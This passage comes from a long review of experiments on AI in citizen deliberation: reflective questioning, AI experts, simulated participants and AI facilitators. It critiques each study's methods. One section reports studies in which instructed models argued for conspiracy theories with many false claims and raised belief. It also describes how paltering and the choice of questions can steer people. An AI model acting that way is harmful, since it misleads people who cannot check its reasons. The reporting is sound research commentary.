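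The illusion also makes the AI's result harder to interpret. People who had talked to the AI felt they understood the policy about as well as those who had watched the video, while writing alone had lowered people's confidence. If most people overestimate their understanding, those who lost confidence may have judged theirs more accurately, so the result may not be a success for the AI. Li and colleagues did not test what anyone knew.

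Admitting a gap in knowledge did not lead to better discussion either, and was associated with slightly weaker justifications. These results may reflect the index as much as the effects of humility, because the index gives no points for "I don't know."

### One model as coach and judge

Gemma 4 31B both questioned the participants and scored their discussions. After seven minutes with the model, participants may have picked up its style of weighing both sides, and the model may then have given higher scores to messages that resembled its own. It scored each message from the discussion alone, without the earlier chats, but participants could still have carried that style into the discussion.

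As one of two checks, Li and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore every message. The two models' scores for the groups correlated at 0.88. This eases concern about random error more than concern about scoring preferences the models may share, because both come from Google.

They also asked people to score 108 messages from 36 of the groups, with three raters for each message. The raters' combined total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but the two totals were within a point of each other for only 48 per cent of the messages. The correlation was highest for justification (0.74), which matters most to the paper's argument. It was close to zero for respect for groups, probably in part because most messages get the same code.

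The check shows that Gemma's scores roughly follow people's idea of a good message. It does not show that people would find the same gap between the conditions, because it pools messages from all three, and the 36 from each are too few to detect a gap of a quarter of a point. Settling this would take raters who did not know how each group had prepared, scoring enough discussions to compare the three conditions. Until then, the main result depends on scores from models, one of which had also coached participants.

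### After the discussion

Right after preparing, people who had talked to the AI said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people who had watched the video (d = 0.16) or written alone (d = 0.17). They also reported more empathy for opponents than people who had written alone (d = 0.15). After the discussion, most of the survey differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI's questions give people part of the benefit of a discussion in advance, and that the other groups catch up once they have had one.

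The numbers only partly fit this. The AI group's lead over the video group in understanding opponents' reasons fell from 0.24 to 0.21 points on the seven-point scale, while its lead in empathy rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The estimates mainly became less certain. The last survey came right after the chat, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects lasted even a day.

### Does equal opinion change rule out steering?

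Between the first and last surveys, people's answers shifted by an average of 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. Li and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone.

Changes of equal average size are weak evidence for that. Suppose that in one town half the members move a point towards closing the high street and half move a point away, and in another, everyone moves a point towards closing it. The average size of the change is one point in both towns, but only the second has shifted its collective view.

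Li and colleagues also report the direction of opinion change, which is better evidence. On average, people in all three conditions moved against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirements, and did not move on public broadcasting. This makes a strong push to one side unlikely on these topics.

The average shift in opinion can still miss other kinds of influence. If an AI drew supporters and opponents alike towards the middle, their movements would cancel out in the average. Similarly, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out that deliberation can produce the same final spread of opinion in two ways. Everyone can move slightly towards the average and keep their place in the order, or some sceptics and supporters can change sides. In the experiment, groups converged most after the AI's questions, but the narrower spread alone does not show which process was at work.

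The timing of the changes did differ. During preparation, 30 per cent of the people talking to the AI changed their rating, compared with 23 per cent of those writing and 17 per cent of those watching the video. In the later group discussion, the AI group moved less than the video group, by 0.55 points compared with 0.70. So some of the change that would have happened among citizens happened in a private chat with the AI instead. People may have done their thinking earlier, but where the change took place matters to anyone who values citizens persuading one another.

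Despite the equal totals, Li and colleagues' experiment gives a council no support for replacing public deliberation with individual reflection. Every participant went on to a discussion, and the main benefit of the AI's questions showed up in what people said to one another there. Public deliberation is expensive, and Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, note that some people already suggest replacing it this way.

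An AI can also steer people through its choice of questions. One participant in the Medicaid study thought that people who receive help should contribute to society, and said that health is the greatest source of wealth. The AI asked how the principle of contributing fitted with the need to be healthy in order to work, and the participant began to find the argument circular. The question was fair and drew on the participant's own words, but it pointed towards a standard objection to work requirements. Asking what should happen to healthy people who choose not to work would have been just as neutral in tone, and might have taken the participant's reasoning in a different direction. Participants mostly rated the AI as neutral, but they could not see the questions it had not asked.

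Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully neutral AI could unintentionally sway opinion, and they call for open prompts and outside audits. One way to audit an AI is to compare the opinion changes it produces with those in deliberative polls. DeliberationBench, a test described in Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, takes this approach. Its designers are concerned by a correlation of zero, or worse, a negative one, but they do not claim that a perfect match would be ideal. They also have to assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed its mind in much the same way.

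### Socratic dialogue and extreme views

Two earlier experiments tested whether an AI's questions can moderate political opinion. In *Beyond argumentation* (October 2025), José Ramón Enríquez, who co-wrote the case for AI facilitation described at the start, reports on about 5,000 people who used deliberation.io, a platform built for deliberation research. His Socratic AI asked them to give the arguments for their position.

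In the first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, Enríquez compared the Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. The grammar condition is a useful control because people in it also used an AI but got no help with their thinking. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than in the other conditions.

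The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change went beyond survey answers. The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had agreed most to begin with. The dialogue may therefore be better at bringing out existing agreement than at creating it.

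It is surprising that this worked, because asking people to argue for their own view should entrench them if Mercier and Sperber are right. Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts suggests a possible explanation. Participants considered more alternative perspectives, but their arguments did not get better. He sees this as a challenge to the standard theory, which attributes the effects of deliberation to better arguments. It is also in slight tension with Li and colleagues' emphasis on better justifications, although they scored what people later said to one another.

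The moderation occurred mainly among people who had little confidence in their views, readily followed cues from political elites and rarely talked to supporters of the other party. Perhaps these people gain most from thinking aloud because they have had the fewest chances to do it. They are also probably the easiest to lead. Participants felt equally in control in all conditions, but this does not rule out that they were led, because people who follow a cue often feel that they made up their own minds.

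A month later, the effects had partly faded and had hardly spread to issues participants had not discussed. This looks more like a changed position on one issue than a new habit of reasoning. Moderation is also a different goal from good reasoning, since an extreme view can be well founded. Li and colleagues forbade their reflector to pursue moderation.

Two other studies suggest that questions may change how people see themselves and their opponents more than they change people's positions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Baten and Mahjabin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 400 people, which found that a Socratic conversation with an LLM can raise intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Many regard this as a fixed trait. In a study by Hruschka and Appel (2026), summarised by the Social Science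 Research Council, people who chatted with a bot that gave counterarguments about aid to Ukraine ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about something else. When the bot also accepted other views and asked questions, people felt warmer towards opponents and more willing to talk to them again. The bot's acceptance and its questions were tested together, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed.

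Governments have begun to use these tools too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which helps run deliberation.io, reports working with partners in the United States and Ghana. In July 2025 Washington, D.C., became the first American city to use the platform, at a public session on how government should use AI. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that users first consider a topic alone, then talk to an AI that prompts them to reflect, and then see how other people's opinions are distributed. The city's technology office concluded that residents wanted AI to help them deal with the government. However, people who choose to discuss AI on an AI platform may well be unusually keen on it, and a single session cannot show whether the AI's questions changed what anybody said.

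## AI that supplies facts and arguments, or speaks for citizens

An AI that only asks questions leaves people to find the facts elsewhere. In a citizens' assembly, the facts come from briefing materials, which give every member the same starting point, and from expert witnesses, who answer questions that no member can. Members hear those answers together, so a rival witness or a member who knows better can dispute them in front of everyone.

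### Who chooses the evidence

Organisers usually choose the briefing and most of the witnesses. Tessler and colleagues propose an "expert on tap", an LLM that members could consult for facts, which would give members some of that choice. Someone worried about deliveries to the high street could ask about them without waiting for the organisers to find a specialist. In April 2025 the University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* went further and suggested that practitioners try out LLMs as expert witnesses, alongside human expertise.

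Members would choose only the questions, though, and the model would select the evidence for each answer, within the sources and instructions its developers had given it. Each member would also get a different answer in private, where nobody else could dispute it. An organiser can check a briefing line by line before the first weekend, but not hundreds of replies written on the spot. Restricting the AI to vetted material helps, but someone still has to choose the material, and the model still picks which parts to use.

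In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, the July paper from DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) accept AI at this stage when it turns a dense information pack into a podcast or video, or sorts the questions that members want to put to experts. They object when AI decides by itself what members do not know, or weighs competing claims for them. By this standard, an on-demand AI expert could be acceptable or not, depending on the question. Answering "How many vans use the high street before ten?" requires a fact, but answering "Would closing it hurt the shops?" requires a judgement about studies that may disagree. Many of the questions that matter to an assembly are probably of the second kind.

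### What conversations with AI do to beliefs

Much of the evidence on how people take in facts from an AI comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants first described the theory and the evidence for it, and they rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists thought that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and so would be hard to change with evidence.

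Costello, Pennycook and Rand then tried to find out why it worked. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, using GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and removed one possible cause at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument.

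So people seem to have responded to reasons rather than to the AI's friendliness or apparent neutrality. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. That is hard in an assembly, because no witness can know the evidence on every claim a member might raise.

The optimism needs qualifying, because AI can also persuade people with false claims. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed an AI to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and how many of the AI's claims were false when it argued for the theory, according to an AI fact-checker with web access.

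| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

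The researchers had allowed the AI to lie in every row except the third. They also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly would not promote the theories. When told to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

Together, the studies suggest that people reason from what the AI tells them but cannot check it during the conversation. If an AI gives a member three invented figures as evidence that pedestrian streets ruin shops, the member may draw a sensible conclusion from them. By Lafont's standard this is still blind deference, because the member cannot test the reasons the AI gave.

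People did not notice the difference either. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and said it gave stronger arguments and more new information. They rated the two about equally unbiased. An organiser who asked members whether an AI expert seemed fair would therefore learn little about its accuracy.

Telling the AI to be accurate made it about two thirds less successful at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Fact-checking each sentence of an AI's answer would miss this.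 A human witness can also mislead this way, but in an assembly another witness may supply the missing context.

Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. A corrective conversation afterwards brought belief below its starting level. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Those who heard the case against the theory became much less willing to share posts supporting it, while those who heard the case for it became only slightly more willing, if at all. Assembly members might likewise keep a doubtful claim to themselves. That would keep the claim out of the discussion, but other members could not correct it, and it could still affect how the member votes.

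AI that supplies facts and arguments might not influence everyone equally. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. Relying on such help may also weaken people's judgment when they later work without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a month-long study of 67 people using GPT-4o, found that participants became worse at spotting fake news without the AI.

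Experiments on conspiracy theories can show only so much about policy. The fact-checker classed 91 per cent of the theories in the 2026 experiments as false, so it was clear which way an accurate AI should push, but there is no such answer to whether a high street should close. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares an AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, comes closer to an assembly's work because it uses policy proposals. People exchange two to ten messages with a randomly assigned LLM about a proposal that a poll has already covered. The design includes a control group partly because half of the twelve topics concern chatbots, and simply using one might teach people something about them.

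### The Turku experiment

In all these studies, people talked to an AI one on one. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment at the University of Turku in Finland that brought AI into group discussions among about 400 students. Its two-by-two design varies whether a group uses AI while learning about the topic and whether it uses AI to integrate members' viewpoints. Groups have AI at both stages, one or neither, so the researchers can separate the two effects and see whether they combine.

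In April 2026, students met over Zoom to discuss how the university should regulate AI in its courses. According to Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, 470 students took part in 86 groups, each with a trained human facilitator. Members spent 20 minutes working out what they needed to know, and then each wrote a question. University experts and an AI agent built on the university's chatbot spent 15 minutes answering, though only some groups had AI agents, according to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*. Each group then spent about an hour writing three recommendations. One of the most common messages was that AI should not replace students' own thinking.

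This is a sensible way to use an on-demand expert, because the group decides what to ask and everyone hears the answer. The researchers had published no comparison of the groups by early December 2026, so we don't know whether this helped. The final report leaves the findings about AI for later publication. A paper was scheduled for 11 September in Leino, Kulha and Vierimaa's panel *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations*, but its abstract gives no figures. The abstract of Blank (2026), *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly*, from the same panel, also reports no results.

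Students rated the discussions highly, giving 9.0 out of 10 for their chance to express an opinion, but these averages combine groups with and without AI. The planned measures of knowledge and critical thinking will be more useful than further ratings. With 86 groups, there are only about 21 for each combination, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect. Because the discussion topic is AI at university, it may also be hard to separate students' opinions of the AI's answers from their opinions of the topic.

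### Speaking in a person's place

In the uses described so far, citizens still speak for themselves. The simplest way for AI to take over some of that is to draft a member's contribution. Chwalisz and colleagues object to polished statements that members present as their own, and prefer a private prompt asking which value or experience a member is drawing on. The objection is strongest when the AI supplies the argument, because a member who reads out an argument they did not think of may be unable to answer the first question about it. Members who know what they want to say but struggle to write it lose little by having an AI tidy their sentences.

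Other systems go further and take part for the person. Chwalisz and colleagues point to proposals by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) to train a model on a participant's stated preferences and let it represent them in a simulated deliberation. They also criticise the company Artificial Societies, which builds a synthetic population from behavioural data and queries it to find out what a public would think. They object that such a population "learns nothing, listens to no one", and that no citizen ends up more capable.

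That would matter less to a council that only wanted the answer, but the answer may also be wrong, because people change their minds when they talk and an agent has to guess how. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a small test in which twenty students discussed the ethics of AI in hiring. The researchers built an agent from each student's views just before the discussion, let the agents talk, and compared the result with what the students thought afterwards. At the start, the students who had looked for jobs held very different views from those who had not. By the end, the students had closed more than three quarters of that gap. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of it as the students did.

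The researchers call this result exploratory, and it rests on only five groups. But on the reasoning task in the paper's title, the agents made the opposite error and agreed too much. If simulated groups sometimes agree too little and sometimes too much, researchers can't simply adjust for the error.

Agents can also speak for people whom nobody has interviewed. In 2025 Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy proposed using LLMs to represent perspectives missing from a policy discussion. Suppose a group discussing the high street includes no wheelchair users. An AI could point out that nobody has mentioned disabled parking, and members could look into it. It could also play a wheelchair user and describe a day in town. Chwalisz and colleagues welcome AI that raises overlooked perspectives or objections, but see a loss when simulated stakeholders replace people's own testimony. The simulated wheelchair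 user's account would seem to come from experience, and members could not ask anyone whether it was accurate.

### How well language models deliberate

Whether an LLM can stand in for a citizen depends partly on how it reasons about contested questions. The most direct evidence comes from *The Deliberative Deficit*, by Maurice Flechtner, which examines discussions among groups of five LLM agents.

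The agents ran on late-2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. They answered the DRI surveys from 12 real assemblies, held two rounds of discussion and answered again. They averaged 2.94 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which runs from 0 to 4, against 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. Their DRI rose only when the instructions spelled out what good deliberation involves, and then by 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. Even that gain is uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

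The average also combines gains on some topics with losses on others. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the agents became less consistent on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. People in assemblies started with widely different views and moved closer together, whereas the agents started with much more similar views and moved slightly apart. In the transcripts, the agents were courteous and elaborated on one another's points, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

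To test whether identical instructions had made the agents alike, Flechtner sorted real members' survey answers into five clusters per topic, turned each cluster into a written set of values, and gave one set to each agent. The spread of views rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 in human assemblies, but the DRI did not improve. In the human assemblies, policy choices converged more than reasons did. The agents' reasons converged while their policy choices did not change, as if they were adjusting their values to suit their policies.

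This is weaker evidence against a personal agent than it seems. It comes from only 60 discussions, on three topics and with two models. The profiles were also built on the five points where each cluster differed most from everyone else, which tends to make the characters sharply distinct. An agent that had interviewed someone for an hour would have more information about them.

Flechtner also cites a study by Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 LLMs with 526 people who had deliberated on the same issues. The average DRI was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the people, but people did consistently better than only 23 of the models and were about level with the rest. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed, although newer models and reasoning models in the study did not do systematically better.

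### Tools and epistemic agents

From this, Flechtner concludes that LLMs can serve as tools in deliberation but should not yet act as epistemic agents. A tool supports people's reasoning while they decide what counts as a good reason. An epistemic agent is a participant whose contributions count as reasoning in their own right. Flechtner's legitimate uses include translating, summarising information for members and prompting individual reflection. As a warning sign, Flechtner suggests watching for users who start to argue with the AI or try to convince it.

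That sign does not work well. People had a conversation with the reflector that Li and colleagues tested, and some defended their views to it, yet reflection prompts are listed as a legitimate use. The single message in *Just the Facts* involved no argument and still affected belief. A member who challenges the expert on tap is probably thinking harder than one who copies its answer.

The definition is more useful than the sign, but how it applies depends as much on the user as on the system. One member may compare an answer about shop income with other sources, while another may accept the same answer without checking it. An assembly therefore cannot determine how members will use the answers when it buys the software. It can make checking easier, for example by showing sources, having the whole table read the answer, and letting a human witness comment on it.

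Human experts are already epistemic agents in assemblies, because their judgement carries weight beyond the facts it contains. Members accept this partly because they can question the expert in public and hear from a rival. So the fact that an AI would also be an epistemic agent is not a sufficient objection. A better reason for caution is Flechtner's evidence that, on value judgements, LLMs start from similar views and do not reliably integrate different ones. That evidence has much less bearing on whether an LLM can report how many vans use a street.

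### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can reply that most people never get to deliberate. Tessler and colleagues note that consultations take time, so people with more time, better coordination or more knowledge can dominate them. Someone who works nights or cares for a parent might manage one interview with an agent, but not six weekends of deliberation. Without the agent, that person may have no say, or have one only through a politician who knows far less about them.

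This is a strong argument for letting agents report what absent people think. An assembly about the high street could learn from them that night workers need to park close to their jobs, and would then have to answer that point. It is a much weaker argument for letting agents vote, because a vote after deliberation should reflect what a person would conclude having heard everyone else, and the classroom experiment suggests that agents predict this poorly. An agent is also harder to hold to account than a politician, who has to defend a decision in public and can lose an election over it.

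Payment, childcare and shorter online sessions can also reach people who would not normally come. In the Turku discussions, 89 per cent of participants gave the €80 payment as one of their reasons for taking part. These measures cost money, but the people who use them take part themselves.

The argument also assumes that agents would attract people who would otherwise not take part. They might appeal just as much to busy people who would have taken part themselves, so fewer citizens would deliberate than before. The *Habermolt* platform is too small to show which effect is larger.

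## AI as a live facilitator of group discussion

An AI facilitator joins a group discussion in which members still give their own reasons and answer one another, so it seems less likely to replace their reasoning than an agent that speaks in their place. But it addresses the whole group while members are making up their minds, and they may take what it writes as a neutral record of what they said.

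### When to speak and what to say

A facilitator can let one person take over by waiting too long, or disrupt a good conversation by speaking too often. Language models seem prone to speaking too often. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, gave ten researchers and six open models excerpts of six consecutive comments from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and radio debates. They asked whether a facilitator should encourage the speakers, restrain them or do nothing. Most of the researchers would have left most discussions alone. The models recommended stepping in far more often, usually to praise or thank somebody. In some of the cases where the models and researchers disagreed most, the speakers were simply telling stories about their own lives and nothing had gone wrong.

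The study compared judgements about excerpts, so it cannot show how a live group would have reacted. The ten people were experts in computational social science rather than working facilitators, and they often disagreed with each other. The models, which included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were far less capable than the best models of 2026. When Tsirmpas and colleagues asked them to predict where the facilitator in the original discussion had spoken, some predicted an intervention nearly every time and others almost never did. Designers therefore can't leave the timing of interventions to a model's default behaviour.

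Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, handle the timing by having the AI score its options before it says anything. Their system, which runs on GPT-5, works like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the program checks the group's chat for a new message.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible messages from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. The three are a summary, a nudge to someone who has contributed little, and a devil's-advocate message, which makes the case for an option the group is about to reject.
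3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the AI stays silent.
4. Before posting, the program checks whether anyone has written in the meantime. If so, it drops the message and starts again with the updated conversation.

Under the scoring instructions, a summary scores higher when people are discussing several things at once or ask what they have covered. A nudge scores higher when someone has said nothing in the last eight to ten messages, and a devil's-advocate message scores higher when everyone agrees quickly without raising an objection. All three score lower if the AI has recently posted a message of the same kind or the discussion has only just begun.

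Suppose three members are discussing the high street. Two agree within a few messages to close it to cars, and the third says only "fine by me". The AI might score a summary at 25, a nudge at 65 and a devil's-advocate message at 85. It would then post something like, "You all seem to favour closing the street. Charging cars would also cut traffic and keep access for disabled drivers. What would closing it do better?"

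The AI does more of the group's work in some of these messages than in others. A nudge only prompts members to contribute. A summary sorts their ideas, which some practitioners think is the core of deliberation. The devil's advocate supplies an argument that no member had made, although Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that a group needs this when nobody in it disagrees.

### A task with hidden information

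Córdova and colleagues tested the system on a hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that others lack. Groups usually do badly at this because people keep discussing what everyone already knows.

The experiment had 414 participants, recruited online, in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick one of three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as teaching and publications, and the right choice was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each. Everyone saw the ratings on four criteria, which included only one of A's exceptional ratings, and each member privately saw the ratings on two more. Before the discussion, one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C.

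A third of the groups talked without AI. In another third, the AI sent private messages to each member. In the rest, it posted to the whole group. Groups chatted for at least five minutes, and then the members voted individually. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the right candidate.

Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either kind of AI. Groups also shared more private information about the right candidate when the AI addressed everyone, averaging 2.3 ratings compared with 1.7 without AI. The average with the private AI was 1.9, which was not a statistically significant increase.

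The result is impressive because the AI was not given the candidates' ratings or the right answer. But the instructions for the shared version listed which criteria each member had private information about, which a facilitator of a real assembly would not know. This let the AI prompt the one person who knew about teaching.

### Better reasoning or more agreement?

A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so an AI that merely persuaded hold-outs to join the majority would also have raised the score. Córdova and colleagues report the first row of the table below. The other rows follow from their odds ratios for unanimous voting (4.11 for the private AI and 4.75 for the shared one).

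| Groups, out of 46 | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The largest change with the AI was that the share of groups with split votes fell from half to less than a fifth. Unanimous groups were hardly more likely to be right with the AI, and slightly more groups agreed on a wrong candidate. Groups with the AI also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement with a choice, adjusted for how much they talked. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from more groups reaching agreement.

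Agreement can still come from good reasoning. There were 14 more unanimous groups and 11 more correct ones with the private AI than without AI, and 15 more unanimous groups and 11 more correct ones with the shared AI. Roughly three quarters of the extra agreement was therefore on the right candidate, compared with the third expected if groups had chosen at random.

But suppose two members of a group already favour A and the third switches from B to A after the AI posts a summary. The group now counts as correct because its vote is unanimous, although its majority has not changed. The third member may have switched because the summary showed her a rating she had missed, or because she wanted the bonus and saw that she was outnumbered. Only the first would be reasoning, but the vote is the same in both cases. Counting majority votes as well as unanimous ones would have helped to separate them.

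From the transcripts, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had enough information by the end, from their own notes and what others had said, to work out for themselves that A was best. At least two members had enough in 18 groups without AI, 23 with the shared AI and only 13 with the private AI. The shared AI seems to have helped information spread. The private AI did not, but groups that used it were right just as often.

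In 15 of the 26 correct groups with the private AI, no more than one member could have worked out the answer. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the AI may have helped people take evidence against their first preference more seriously. Others may have simply believed someone who said that A had three exceptional ratings. A hiring committee might be satisfied with that, since it chose the right professor. By Lafont's standard, members who vote for a conclusion they could not have checked are deferring to somebody. Based on the small numbers in this breakdown, the shared AI seems more likely than the private AI to strengthen members' own reasoning.

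Participants also preferred the shared condition, rating it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. People who received private messages disliked not knowing what the AI was telling the others. One participant in the shared condition wrote that the AI "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did". This is somewhat concerning because the tool is meant to help people understand one another.

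### More facts, same decisions

An earlier and larger experiment found no gain in accuracy. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave each of 281 groups (1,475 people in total) ten minutes to choose a city for a big sporting event. Groups had no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

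The AI facilitator was good at getting people to contribute. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator (d = 0.61). All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without a facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. Its messages also averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans.

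The decisions did not improve. The right city won in 31 per cent of groups without help, 21 per cent with the reminder, 30 per cent with a human facilitator and 23 per cent with an AI facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad points its own members mentioned. By that method, 63 per cent of the AI groups would have found the right city. The groups had most of the evidence but stuck with their first favourite, and they seem to have given more weight to facts about that favourite than to facts about its rivals.

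Several differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. Córdova and colleagues used a stronger model, let it stay silent and had it argue against early agreement, and they attribute the gain in accuracy partly to this design. The starting positions may matter just as much. In the city task, everyone began with information that favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the professor task each person began with a different favourite. Mercier and Sperber would expect the professor group to do better even with the same facilitator, since its members had a reason to test one another's arguments. The professor task also had a simpler rule for the right answer, because people only had to count exceptional ratings. Until someone varies these things one at a time, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI's design.

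### A task with no right answer

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, came closer to the value questions an assembly faces by asking people to divide real money among charities. In November 2025, 879 people took part in groups of three. In each of three rounds, they privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and divided it again. Their decisions determined how $7,200 was split among nine charities.

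The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each with only a brief instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and is more useful because every group had one round without a facilitator. In another round, the AI mainly summarised. In the remaining round, it looked for six common problems, such as drifting off topic or agreeing without giving reasons, and used a matching remedy when it found one.

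Parisi and colleagues scored consensus from 0 to 100 by how closely the three members' allocations matched. Discussion raised the score by 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarising AI and 26.4 with the problem-spotting AI. The differences were not statistically significant.

That does not rule out a benefit in harder conversations, because these groups had very little room to improve. Without AI, the median group ended with a perfect 100. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and groups that agreed more got more weight in the final payout.

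Even so, participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. Those who liked the summaries said these gave the discussion structure, and those who liked the problem-spotting version said its questions made them think. People who cared more about where the money went were less likely to prefer talking without AI. Those who did prefer no AI often said their group had agreed easily anyway, and one complained that the AI disrupted the natural flow of thinking.

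### Who does the talking

The AI wrote a great deal. The table shows the average number of words in a five-minute discussion.

| Facilitator | Written by the three members | Written by the AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarising | 128 | 186 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, problem-spotting | 132 | 120 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, brief instruction | 122 | 226 | 65% |
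| Gemini 2.5 Flash, brief instruction | 116 | 539 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, brief instruction | 100 | 579 | 85% |

The last three rows come from the first experiment, which had no discussions without AI, so the first row is only a rough comparison for them. In the second experiment, members wrote almost as much with the AI as without it, so the AI mostly added text rather than replacing theirs. But at an ordinary pace of about 240 words a minute, reading GPT-5 mini's messages would take nearly half of the five minutes. Participants in the first experiment nevertheless preferred the two wordier models to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote the least and whose group members wrote the most.

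Members did not share the talking more equally when the AI was there. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each of the three members sent. It was practically the same without AI (2.22), with the summarising version (2.39) and with the problem-spotting version (2.14). The last result is surprising because that version had instructions to look for uneven participation and bring in the quiet member. It flagged the problem 277 times in 225 discussions.

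Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because many people who preferred the AI said afterwards that it made sure everyone was heard. The evidence for an illusion is weaker than the phrase suggests, because participants did not report feeling more included when asked directly. After each round, they rated how far they had felt heard and understood, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either version.

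Counting messages also leaves out part of what people may have meant by being heard. Someone who writes two short messages has more of a voice if the AI repeats their point and the others respond to it. Researchers would need to trace whose points reached the final allocation to tell whether members were mistaken about being heard or had noticed something the count missed.

### How a summary can steer a group

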